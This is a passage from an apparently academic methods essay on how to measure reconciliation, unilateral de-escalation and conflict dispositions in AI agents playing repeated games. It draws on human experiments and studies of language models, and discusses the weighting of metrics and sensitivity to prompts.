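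Experimenters can match AI agents more closely than they can match animals. They can save a game just before a provocation and continue it many times from that point, reversing one agent's move in half of the continuations and leaving it unchanged in the rest. Both sets of continuations have the same agents, history and number of rounds.

However, the primatologists' formula doesn't transfer directly to the prisoner's dilemma. Chimpanzees make friendly contact only occasionally on a quiet day, so a fight can make it happen sooner. Agents that get on well already cooperate in nearly every control round, so a provocation can only delay their cooperation. The formula would classify such pairs as dispersed even if they recovered within two rounds.

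It makes more sense to measure the delay, which is the average number of rounds until mutual cooperation after a provocation minus the average number in the control games. Suppose each of two agents cooperates in 80% of rounds whatever its partner does. Both cooperate in 64% of rounds, so mutual cooperation appears on average 1 / 0.64 = 1.6 rounds after a provocation. It also takes 1.6 rounds in the control games, so the delay is 0. The short time is not evidence of quick reconciliation, because the provocation had no effect on either agent. Two copies of Llama, using the one-round probabilities, take 3.9 rounds after a provocation and 1 round in the control games, a delay of 2.9.

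An experimenter can also compare the control and provoked games round by round. Llama's copies would cooperate with each other in all control games, but in only 25% of provoked games one round after the defection, 45% after two rounds and 59% after three. The gap falls below 5 percentage points in round 11. This comparison works for pairs that cooperated inconsistently from the start, because it measures their return to their own normal level instead of to perfect cooperation.

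The original formula is still useful for conciliatory acts that are rare in ordinary play, such as giving points back to a partner. If these acts happen sooner after a provocation than they do in the control games, the agents are responding to the conflict.

The count of rounds to reconciliation should start at the first provocation, so that it includes the retaliation that follows. In the field studies, if fighting resumed within two minutes, Preuschoft and colleagues restarted the observation once the fighting stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, restarting the count at every defection would give every reconciled pair a time of 1, because mutual cooperation always begins in the round after the last defection.

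### Pairs that never reconcile

The average time to reconciliation is infinite if even one pair never reconciles, and leaving such pairs out makes the others look representative. Suppose seven of ten pairs reconcile after 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 rounds, and the other three are still in conflict when the experiment stops after 30. The average for the seven is 3.7 rounds, but this leaves out the three pairs that hadn't reconciled.

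The median for all ten pairs is 4.5 rounds, halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest times. It doesn't depend on how long the three unresolved conflicts would have lasted, but it can be calculated only if at least half of the pairs reconcile. It also doesn't show how severe the failures were, since it would be the same if the pairs that took 7 rounds or longer had all reconciled in round 6.

A *restricted mean* counts every unresolved conflict as lasting for the whole observation period, so it is defined for every pair, unlike the ordinary mean. For the ten pairs it is (26 + 3 × 30) / 10 = 11.6 rounds. Calculated from the one-round probabilities with a limit of ten rounds, it is 3.2 for two copies of GPT-5, 3.7 for Llama, 6.6 for Gemini, and 10 for both Claude and GPT-4o.

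The choice of time limit can reverse a comparison of restricted mean times to reconciliation. Suppose pairs of one kind always reconcile after 12 rounds, while pairs of another kind reconcile after 2 rounds in 80% of cases and never in the rest. With a limit of 10 rounds, the restricted means are 10 and 3.6, so the second kind appears to reconcile faster. With a limit of 100, they are 12 and 21.6, so the first kind does. Researchers should therefore state the limit and report the share of pairs that reconciled. If games end at random before the limit, they also need to correct for censoring, as they would for feuds.

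### How long peace must hold

A single round of mutual cooperation can be a coincidence. Two agents that choose by tossing coins both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, so on average they "reconcile" after 4 rounds. The average wait rises to 20 rounds if the definition requires two rounds of mutual cooperation in a row, and to 84 if it requires three. Requiring three in a row therefore excludes most coincidental reconciliations in a game of ordinary length.

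The minimum does not affect the times calculated from the one-round probabilities, because all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. It matters for agents that relapse into conflict. Suppose a pair needs 3 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, and each peaceful round has a 10% chance of leading to a new conflict just like the first. The average time to the start of a peace that meets the minimum is then 3 rounds with a minimum of one, 4.0 with a minimum of three and 5.8 with a minimum of five. Reporting times for two or three minimums shows how fragile the peace is.

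If the computer introduces errors, the analyst should judge peace by the moves agents intended. At the Harvard experiment's error rate of 1/8, two players who always meant to cooperate would both appear to cooperate in only 77% of rounds, and would go three rounds in a row without a visible defection only 45% of the time.

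## Moves to de-escalate before the other side does

If two agents each repay the full harm they receive, their feud continues until one of them does less harm than usual. An agent makes a *unilateral de-escalation* when it does less harm than it usually would in reply to the same provocation, and its partner has not yet reduced its own harm.

If every drop from an agent's previous move counted as de-escalation, the measure would be simpler, but two agents that each return half of what they receive would count as de-escalating on every turn, even though neither treats its partner more gently than usual. Their low slopes already reflect this mildness.

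In the exchange between A and B, A answered 6 points with 3 when B had only escalated. Whether this was a de-escalation depends on what A usually does after receiving 6 points:

| A's usual reply to 6 points | What A's 3 points amount to |
|---|---|
| 6 | A de-escalation of 3 points |
| 3 | An ordinary reply |
| 2 | An unusually harsh reply |

The exchange is too short to show which row applies. The line fitted to A's three replies predicts 3.9 points after a provocation of 6, so A seems to have held back 0.9 points. But that fit includes the reply being tested. Without it, the line predicts 6.7 points, and the apparent reduction grows to 3.7. A better method is to send many fresh copies of A a single 6-point provocation outside any feud and use their replies as the baseline.

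### Hard cases

*Random variation* produces some low replies from any agent whose behaviour isn't fixed. If fresh copies of A send 3 points or fewer 10% of the time, one reply of 3 during a feud is weak evidence that the feud made A hold back. In 100 such situations, the experimenter should expect about 10 low replies by chance. If there are 25, the extra 15 suggest that the feud had an effect.

An agent may have to send less because its budget has run out, so the analyst should leave out every turn on which it had too little left for its usual reply.

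*A pause before a larger blow* looks like restraint at first. Some of the students in the experiment by Fehl and colleagues saved their revenge for the last punishment round. An agent that usually sends 4 points a turn, but instead sends 0, 0 and 12, does its usual amount of harm over the three turns. A reduction should therefore count as de-escalation only if the total over a stated number of turns is lower.

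Surrender meets the definition, since an agent that stops retaliating while still under attack reduces the harm it does before the other side does. On the first turn, it looks the same as a peace offer. Observers can distinguish the two only if the attacks continue, because an agent that was making an offer eventually retaliates again. It makes sense to count both and to report how much the agent lost afterwards.

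An agent that never retaliates has a usual reply of 0 and can't send less, so it has no opportunities to de-escalate. Its de-escalation rate is therefore undefined, but its forgiveness rate of 100% already describes its behaviour.

### What to measure

An agent has an opportunity to de-escalate when its partner has just harmed it without holding back, the agent's usual reply is above 0, and the agent has enough resources to send it. The *rate of unilateral de-escalation* is the share of these opportunities on which the agent sends less than usual.

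If A and B both usually repay in full, A had two opportunities, in moves 3 and 5. In move 3 it matched B's 4 points, and in move 5 it held back, so its rate is 1/2. B had opportunities in moves 2 and 4 and escalated both times, so its rate is 0.

Moves 6 and 7 came after the partner had held back, so they count toward a separate measure, the *answer rate*, which is the share of a partner's de-escalations that an agent answers by also holding back. B received 3 points and sent 1, and A then received 1 and sent none, so both have an answer rate of 1. An answer must also be smaller than the usual reply, because B would have dropped from 6 points to 3 just by copying A. An agent that never de-escalates first but always answers is a good partner for one that does de-escalate first, but two copies of it could keep retaliating against each other indefinitely.

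The *size* of A's de-escalation was 3 points, or half its usual reply. *Persistence* is the number of turns an agent keeps its replies low when its partner doesn't do the same. If a scripted partner sends 6 points every turn and the agent replies with 3, 3, 3 and then 6, the agent persisted for three turns.

*Cost* is what the agent gives up by holding back, and *risk* is what it could lose if the partner takes advantage. Punishment games measure both poorly. When A sent 3 points instead of 6, it saved 3 tokens and was no more exposed to B's next attack than before. A selfish agent that saw no use in revenge would have done the same. To find out whether an agent will take a risk for peace, the experimenter needs a game in which holding back means giving up income or protection.

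### A game with degrees of cooperation

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who has been defecting can reduce the harm only by cooperating fully. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates after mutual defection always loses 1 point if the partner defects again. Both players also move at once, so if both return to cooperation in the same round, neither went first. An experimenter can still measure how often an agent cooperates after mutual defection and how long it keeps cooperating, but not whether it would accept a small risk and refuse a large one.

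Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, used a graded version of the game. Each player had 20 chips and chose how many to turn from white to blue. In half of the pairs, the white sides showed missiles and the blue sides factories. A player earned

2 × (chips the partner turned) − (chips the player turned).

Turning a chip cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2. If both players turned all 20 chips, each earned 20 units. If only one did, that player lost 20 and the other gained 40. A cautious player could turn 4 chips and risk only 4 units, so the number of chips turned measures both the size of a concession and its cost.

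Sixty-four pairs of male students played 55 rounds. By the last five rounds, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were turning hardly any chips and 21 were in between. The missile and factory labels made no difference to these totals.

In 14 pairs, exactly one player turned more than half of his chips during the first five rounds. Ten of these pairs (71%) ended up cooperating, compared with 16 of the other 50 (32%). But players seldom kept making one-sided moves when their partner didn't respond. In the pairs that ended in mutual defection, such moves became much rarer after the first five rounds. Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that one player has to move first and the other has to respond quickly.

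The comparison doesn't prove that the first moves caused the later cooperation, since both players were free to choose and some partners may have been easier to persuade. Partners could also misread a concession. One participant first thought the other player was "stupid" for letting him win, and only later realised it was an invitation to cooperate.

A few changes would make the game suitable for taking all the measures with AI agents. The players would take turns, so the log shows who moved first, and the game would end at random. A scripted partner would turn no chips for several moves, then either answer the agent's concessions or keep ignoring them. The experimenter could also score messages separately, if agents were allowed to send one before each move.

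### Osgood's proposal and its tests

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race. One side announces a small concession and carries it out without waiting for an agreement. If the other side responds in kind, the next concession can be riskier. If the other side attacks, the first side retaliates in a limited way and then resumes its concessions. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

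In the chip game, a player following this plan might turn 4 chips and, if the partner responds, go on to 8, 12, 16 and 20. The player loses 12 units if three attempts at 4 chips go unanswered, and 20 units if a single attempt at 20 does. But the partner may overlook a small step or take it for chance, which is one reason to announce it.

Pilisuk and colleagues' free play did not test this plan, and they recommended that future studies use partners controlled by the experimenter. Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal directly in 1968. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people play three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated player. The simulated player cooperated half the time in the first block. In the second, it either continued this or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. In the third,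 it always cooperated.

The simulated player behaved the same way towards everybody in the third block, so a difference between the two groups there would be a lasting effect of the conciliatory phase in the second block. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of the announcements, the cooperation and the retaliation, because the strategy combined them. An experimenter with language models could add a group that sees the same moves without the announcements, and another that sees the announcements without the matching moves.

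### Giving up the means to fight

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, studied a game in which a player who disarms first can lose everything. Two players each receive the same number of points and decide how many to spend on fighting. The rest is their income. If neither spends anything, both keep all their points. Otherwise a lottery decides the winner, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spent. The winner then chooses how much of the loser's income to take.

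With 100 points each, two selfish players would each spend 50. The winner would end up with 100 and the loser with nothing, an average of 50. A player who offers peace by spending nothing against an opponent who spends 50 is certain to lose, and the opponent can take all 100 points. The player therefore gives up an average of 50 points for that period and risks losing 100.

Seventy-six people played this version for ten periods against changing opponents and ten against the same one. Against changing opponents, average spending rose from 52% of the points to 72%. Players with the worse chance of winning tended to spend more in the next period, but those with the better chance didn't cut back to match. Against the same opponent, spending averaged 38%, mainly because 13 of the 38 pairs went at least five periods without fighting. Five of these pairs were peaceful from the start, and the other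 eight made peace after fighting.

Lacomba and colleagues found that in the first five periods, peace followed 24% of the fights in which one player had spent nothing, meaning that both players spent nothing in the next period. Peace never followed any other fight. When the winner had taken relatively little from the undefended opponent, peace followed 44% of the time, compared with 6% when the winner had taken more.

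The 24% represents eight successes among 33 lone offers. Those offers were spread across 20 pairs, so some pairs had more than one, and 40% of the pairs reached peace. An experimenter who stopped after the first unanswered offer would underestimate how often repeated offers lead to peace.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of when an offer is worth making. Peace yields 50 more points per period than fighting, so an offer with a 24% chance of success gains an average of 12 points for each remaining period. Making the offer loses 50 points, so the average gain exceeds the loss if more than four periods remain. This assumes that the peace lasts and that a failed offer leaves the conflict as it was.

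Lacomba and colleagues suggest that a lone offer may be necessary for peace, but their figure of 0% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Their percentages correspond to about 107 fights in which both players spent something. In the pairs that never settled into peace, players spent nothing 8% of the time. If two players did this independently, both would switch to zero together in 0.64% of periods, or less than once in 107. We would therefore expect to see no such cases even if simultaneous disarmament worked well.

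Only a complete cut preceded peace, which also seems to conflict with Osgood's advice to start with small steps. But the rules favoured complete cuts, because a fight broke out if either player spent even one point. A player who went from 50 points to 25 and then to 10 was still at war. In the chip game, by contrast, each extra chip benefits the partner immediately.

#### When restraint is also profitable

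In another version, the winner announced how much to take, and the loser could then destroy some or all of the remaining income. Taking little became a sensible way to avoid destruction, and it no longer predicted peace. After a lone offer, peace followed 35% of the time when the winner took relatively little and 33% when the winner took more. In a third version, the loser had to decide first whether to destroy income, so taking little was again a real sacrifice. Peace then followed 44% of the time when the winner took little and 19% when the winner took more.

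The most plausible explanation is that players considered both an act's cost and its effect. But the winners chose how much to take, so those who took little may have been more peaceful to begin with. Destroying income to punish the winner didn't make peace more likely in either version.

### Apologies, payments and what follows them

Agents can also try to de-escalate with words, which don't affect the payoffs. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that apologise also change their conduct. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. For example, if one copy had defected while the other cooperated, the defector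 had a penalty of 0 and the cooperator had 10.

The study produced 8,640 game records. In 8,160 of them, apologising carried no penalty. In the other 480, a copy that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty as compensation. Each record ended after the next choice.

These are the results after one copy had defected and the other had cooperated:

| Model | Offender cooperated after a free apology | Its partner cooperated | Offender paid, when it could | Both cooperated after a payment |
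|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

A single conciliation score would hide most of these differences between the models. When payment was possible, all four models apologised after every lone defection, so a count of apologies would rank them equally. A count of payments would put Mistral first and Gemini last. But Gemini cooperated in the next round in all 30 cases, while Mistral did so in 18. Mistral's partner cooperated only once in those 30 games, so it did not reciprocate most of Mistral's concessions.

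A model can cooperate less often when it apologises. After both copies had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the cases in which it apologised and in 94% of those in which it didn't. Claude showed the opposite pattern, cooperating in 79% of cases with an apology and 51% of those without.

#### Did the payments work?

Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that the models chose when to apologise and pay, so the apology or the payment may not have caused the differences. For Claude, both copies cooperated more often after an unpaid apology (9 of 16) than after a paid one (3 of 14).

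The results for Gemini are more suggestive. Its partner cooperated in all 8 games with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. The two copies decided separately, and a paying copy could not choose a friendlier partner, so something it sent probably influenced the partner, unless the payments were concentrated in one of the three payoff tables. But the influence could have come from the wording of the message rather than the payment. One paying copy wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally, which may have mattered as much as the five points. Attaching the same message to payments of 0, 2 and 5 points, chosen at random, would separate the effect of the payment from that of the wording.

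#### Words that mean the wrong thing

Some mismatches between what the models said and what they did may come from misunderstanding the game. The models saw defection labelled as Option A and cooperation as Option B. In one game, Claude had defected, paid its partner two points and proposed that both play Option A from then on so that they would do better. Both did, and both did worse than if they had cooperated. Mistral also recommended Option A in its messages in the 30 games with optional payment in which its partner had exploited it. It apologised every time, offered a payment of zero, and defected in the next round.

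A scorer who reads only the tone of these messages would count them as conciliatory. The agents also did what they had proposed, so a scorer who compares the recommended option with the next move would call the messages honest. Before testing an agent, the experimenter should ask it which pair of choices gives the lowest total penalty, and analyse wrong answers separately.

#### Repeating an unanswered apology

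Most of the records with free apologies also included a made-up earlier round, and the experimenters varied who had apologised in it, which gives a measure of persistence in apologising. After defecting alone, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the earlier round, and 23% of the time if only it had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. Claude apologised much less when its earlier apology had gone unanswered, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time in both situations.

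Whether the models would also persist in cooperating is a different matter, and it would take several more rounds to find out.

#### When people can explain themselves

*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) varied whether people could communicate, which makes the effect of words easier to identify. In Valencia, 192 students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Rounds 11 to 20 included a punishment stage and a second stage in which players could retaliate. Some groups could send a message stating how much people should contribute and why. In others, anyone who punished in the second stage had to write to the target.

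| Communication | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Message about contributions | 15.0 |
| Message with second-stage punishment | 15.4 |
| Both | 14.1 |

Being able to communicate raised contributions by 40% to 54%. First-stage punishment didn't differ between the groups, and there was only some indication that people retaliated less when they could communicate. So an increase in cooperation doesn't by itself show that anyone de-escalated.

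Second-stage punishment is also an imperfect measure of retaliation here, because players could punish anyone in that stage, not just those who had punished them. Andrighetto and colleagues found that players who had punished somebody in the first stage were more likely to punish the same person again in the second, so some apparent retaliation was a continued attack. The messages also mixed peace offers with demands, since many were friendly or asked for higher contributions in the next round.

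After each conflict, an experimenter should record what the agent said, what it gave up, what it did next and how its partner responded. An announced concession counts as kept only if the agent's next move matches it.

### Crisis simulations and fixed weights

Some researchers have language models act for rival countries in simulated crises. The models choose from a ladder of actions that runs from concessions to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues used this approach in 2024, and Payne did so in 2026. A ladder offers many degrees of harm, but its rungs have no natural unit like tokens. To calculate an escalation score, the researcher has to give each action a weight. Here is a made-up example:

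| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Concession | −2 |
| Waiting | 0 |
| Threat | 5 |
| Sanctions | 10 |
| Military strike | 30 |

A country that launches a strike and then moves down to sanctions while its rival keeps attacking has made a large unilateral de-escalation, but it still scores +10 for the turn when it imposes sanctions. A country that nobody has provoked can score −2 by offering a concession. On this scale, the second country looks more peaceful, although only the first has held back under attack. Waiting has the same problem, because it scores 0 both on a quiet day and immediately after a missile strike.

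Adding up the weights also assumes that actions can cancel each other out. With the weights above, 15 concessions offset one military strike. This is hard to defend if the strike kills people or starts a war that the concessions can't stop. A total over the whole game also ignores the order of events, so 15 concessions before a strike count the same as 15 after it, even though they mean quite different things.

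The choice of weights can decide which model looks more dangerous. Suppose a strike counts for 30 points and a sanction for 10. A model that orders one strike and otherwise waits scores 30, while a model that imposes sanctions four times scores 40. If the researcher raises the weight of a strike to 50, the first model scores higher. The severity of an action may also depend on its target, since sanctions that barely affect a large economy could ruin a small one.

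Surrender scores very well if the ladder treats it as the largest possible concession. A model could then do well by giving in to every threat, which might encourage further threats from its rivals. The score alone wouldn't distinguish this model from one that offers limited concessions and withdraws them when its rival takes advantage.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by publishing every action alongside the total score and checking whether the ranking of models stays the same under other reasonable weights. To measure unilateral de-escalation, they could pause a simulation just after a rival's attack, run it many times from that point, and compare the model's choices with its usual response to the same attack at the start of a crisis. This comparison only requires them to agree on which actions are less severe than others, not by how much.

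## Whether the measures together describe a disposition

An agent has a disposition towards conflict if it responds to harm in much the same way on different occasions, with different partners and in different games. Each measure could be accurate without showing such a disposition, because the measures may rank agents differently and a score may depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the model being tested.

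### Five simple strategies compared

A responsiveness slope and a retaliation ratio can't be calculated from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but most of the other measures can. The last two columns below cover ten rounds. "Points lost" is how many fewer points a strategy earns against a partner that always defects than the 10 it would earn by always defecting too. "Partner's gain" is how many more points a partner earns by defecting in every round than by cooperating in every round.

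| Strategy | Forgiveness rate | Drop in cooperation after exploitation | Cooperation after mutual defection | Rounds to reconciliation, two copies after one error | Points lost to a constant defector | Partner's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | +20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | never | 1 | −16 |
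| Grim | 0 | 1 | 0 | never | 1 | −16 |
| Always-defect | no cases | no cases | 0 | never | 0 | +10 |

Always-cooperate scores best on every measure of peace. It forgives every defection, and two copies return to mutual cooperation one round after an error. It is also the easiest to exploit, since a partner that always defects scores 50 points in ten rounds while it scores zero. Strategies lower in the table are less peaceful and lose less to a constant defector.

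Generous tit-for-tat gives up 4 points to a constant defector, but the defector earns 26 points against it and would have earned 30 by cooperating. Always-defect loses nothing, but it gives its partner a reason to defect too, because cooperating with it earns 0. Partners have an incentive to defect against both the most and the least peaceful strategies in the table.

Tit-for-tat and grim have identical rows, although only grim falls into permanent mutual defection after an error. A column for cooperation after exploiting a partner would separate them, because tit-for-tat always cooperates in that case and grim never does. A column for the termination probability would only repeat the forgiveness rates.

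### One index or a profile

A single index of conflict-proneness gives someone choosing between two agents a ranking. If researchers fix the formula in advance, the index also stops them from highlighting whichever measure suits their conclusion. Averaging several measures can reduce noise, but only if they rise and fall together. Among the five strategies, forgiveness and resistance to exploitation move in opposite directions, so averaging them loses most of the information in both.

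The weights can then determine the result. The baseline answers that Pal and colleagues collected from five models are enough to calculate how much each model would lose to a constant defector. The table combines these losses with the ten-round restricted mean times to reconciliation given earlier. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Rounds to reconcile | Points lost in ten rounds | Rounds + points | Rounds + 3 × points |
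|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

If a lost point counts as much as a round of conflict, GPT-5 comes first and GPT-4o fourth. If a lost point counts three times as much, the order of the first four models reverses. Claude is last under any weights because no other model does worse on either measure. A profile can support this kind of comparison without weights.

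An index that adds up scores also tends to favour extreme strategies. Suppose the index averages the forgiveness rate and the share of the 10 points that a strategy keeps against a constant defector. Always-cooperate scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and always-defect also scores 0.5 if its missing forgiveness rate counts as 0. Generous tit-for-tat scores (0.33 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.47, and no choice of weights would put it first. If the index multiplied the two numbers instead, generous tit-for-tat would score 0.2 and every other strategy would score 0.

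A profile is the better default for research. An operator can still build an index for a particular purpose, because the operator knows how much harm each kind of failure would do. For example, constant defectors pose a high risk to agents that trade with strangers but little risk to agents that only meet the operator's other agents.

### Five traits from an early study

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, compiled an early profile of this kind. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played against the randomly cooperating partners described earlier, and the researchers scored five traits:

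- *Niceness*: whether the player avoided being the first to defect.
- *Forgiveness*: how often it cooperated again after a defection, with a lower score if it kept defecting once the opponent had returned to cooperation.
- *Retaliation*: how often it defected straight after an unprovoked defection.
- *Troublemaking*: how often it defected although the opponent had just cooperated.
- *Emulation*: how often it copied the opponent's last move.

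Niceness and troublemaking cover unprovoked aggression, which retaliation and forgiveness leave out. Fontana and colleagues also reported every trait at many levels of opponent hostility. Against opponents that mostly defected, all three models retaliated often and seldom returned to cooperation. Against opponents that cooperated more than half the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became more forgiving, while Llama 3 kept defecting without provocation unless its opponent always cooperated. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same conditions. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

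The five traits overlap. Let *c* be the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperated, *t* the troublemaking score, and *r* the share of the opponent's defections that the player answered with a defection. Then

emulation = *c*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *c*)*r*.

*r* differs from the retaliation score only in including defections that the player provoked. Emulation therefore mostly repeats two other traits, and it also depends on the opponent. A player that never makes trouble and retaliates 30% of the time has an emulation score of 0.93 against an opponent that cooperates in 90% of rounds, but 0.51 against one that cooperates in 30%.

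Niceness has a similar flaw, because a player can't defect first if its opponent already has. A player that chooses every move by coin toss counts as nice in 95% of games against an opponent that cooperates 10% of the time, but in only 18% against one that cooperates 90% of the time. These figures assume that both players count as nice if they first defect in the same round. This may be why the models in the study scored as nice against hostile opponents while often defecting without provocation in the same games.

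*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile that avoids double counting. It converts the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy into four other numbers, an overall level of cooperation and three differences. *Reciprocity* is how much more an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. *Persistence* is the same difference for the agent's own last move, and *matching* is how much more it cooperates after both made the same move than after they made different ones. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two, while grim scores 0.5 on all three, so the profile distinguishes the two strategies.

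Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models that Han and colleagues tested. They interpret this as agents responding more to their own last move than to their partner's. However, they had told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish", and they calculated the scores from both groups together. If half of the agents always cooperated and the other half always defected, persistence would be 1 even though no agent responded to its own last move. Calculating the scores separately for each instruction would remove this problem.

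### The same game in different words

Two audits in 2026 tested whether cooperation stays the same when only the presentation of the game changes. Agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each with a persona (a short description of its role) that told it to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. The experimenters wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They also described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms, and showed past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

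Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the October audit, gives the largest difference in cooperation that each change produced between two copies of a model, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
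| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

In the May audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, DeepSeek's cooperation differed by about 1 point between the paragraph and the list, while GPT-5.2's differed by 76 points. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters.

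Some of the changes affected more than presentation. The list version has a separate line telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive, which the paragraph version mentions only in passing. The risk version calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable", although cooperating is the only move that can earn 0. The program also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't interpret an answer after one retry, so a format that produced more unclear answers would have lowered the recorded cooperation rate. The 75-point difference is therefore a doubtful measure of formatting alone, but it does show how much a result can depend on choices that most researchers would consider trivial.

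Whether the persona was written as a paragraph or a list mattered more for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini when each played a copy of itself than when it played scripted opponents. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed between the two formats by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 points against a copy. DeepSeek's difference was about 9 points smaller against a copy. The larger differences are probably because one copy's early defection leads the other to defect in return, so a slight difference in how often agents defect turns into a long conflict. Tests with scripted opponents can therefore underestimate how much wording affects two agents playing each other.

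#### One added sentence

The audits measured only cooperation and payoffs, so they don't show what happened to forgiveness or retaliation. Pal and colleagues tested this by repeating their questions about the previous round with one sentence added to the prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect always or almost always, and "Be a saint" made four of them always cooperate. These reversals are weak evidence against a disposition, because the models were following an instruction about how to treat the partner.

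Milder sentences are more revealing. The original prompt already told the models that their reward was their total number of points. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Adding "Play like a pro", which doesn't recommend any kind of conduct, changed Llama's strategy to grim and Claude's to *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. With this sentence, two copies of Llama would never reconcile after an error, though they needed 3.9 rounds without it. Two copies of Claude would reconcile in 2 rounds, though they never did without it.

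#### Different units and different stories

Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. Five models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves, in five languages. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of moves at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. Depending on the scale, Grok would look more hostile than Claude or far more cooperative.

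At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues can't identify the cause, but the models may sometimes have treated penalties as rewards. In that case, the move that counts as cooperation would earn a player more whatever its partner did, so a selfish player would choose it. The Arabic and Chinese prompts even included an instruction to maximise a reward. Asking the models which outcome is best for each player would have tested this explanation.

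Indexes of stability, like indexes of conflict, depend on how their components are weighted. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which models played four games, presented either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. GPT-4's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0% in the business version to 99% in the friends version. The paper weighted the games equally and found GPT-3.5 more stable than GPT-4. In the two games where the players' interests conflict least, however, GPT-4's cooperation changed by an average of 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 21, so counting only those games would reverse the ranking. GPT-3.5 was also stable because it cooperated little in both versions, so a stable score doesn't imply that an agent plays well.

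Even the amount of history in the prompt can affect whether a model cooperates. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against a constant defector. When the prompt included every past round, Llama 2 began defecting after five to ten rounds but was back to full cooperation after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, a difference that a ten-round experiment would have missed.

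### Reliability and validity

Psychologists check *test-retest agreement* by giving people the same test twice and seeing whether those who scored high the first time do so again. With language models, repeating an identical prompt mostly measures the randomness in their answers. *Reliability* is more informative if it also takes wording into account:

reliability = variance between agents / (variance between agents + variance from wording and chance).

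Suppose the true forgiveness rates of a set of models have a standard deviation of 0.2, and rewording the prompt shifts each model's rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 as well. Ignoring sampling error, the reliability of a single wording is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. Averaging over four wordings cuts the variance due to wording to 0.01 and raises the reliability to 0.8. Asking each model the same 50 questions twice with one wording would give a correlation of about 0.94 between the two rounds, but this would overstate how well the test measures disposition, because each model's reaction to the wording would be repeated too.

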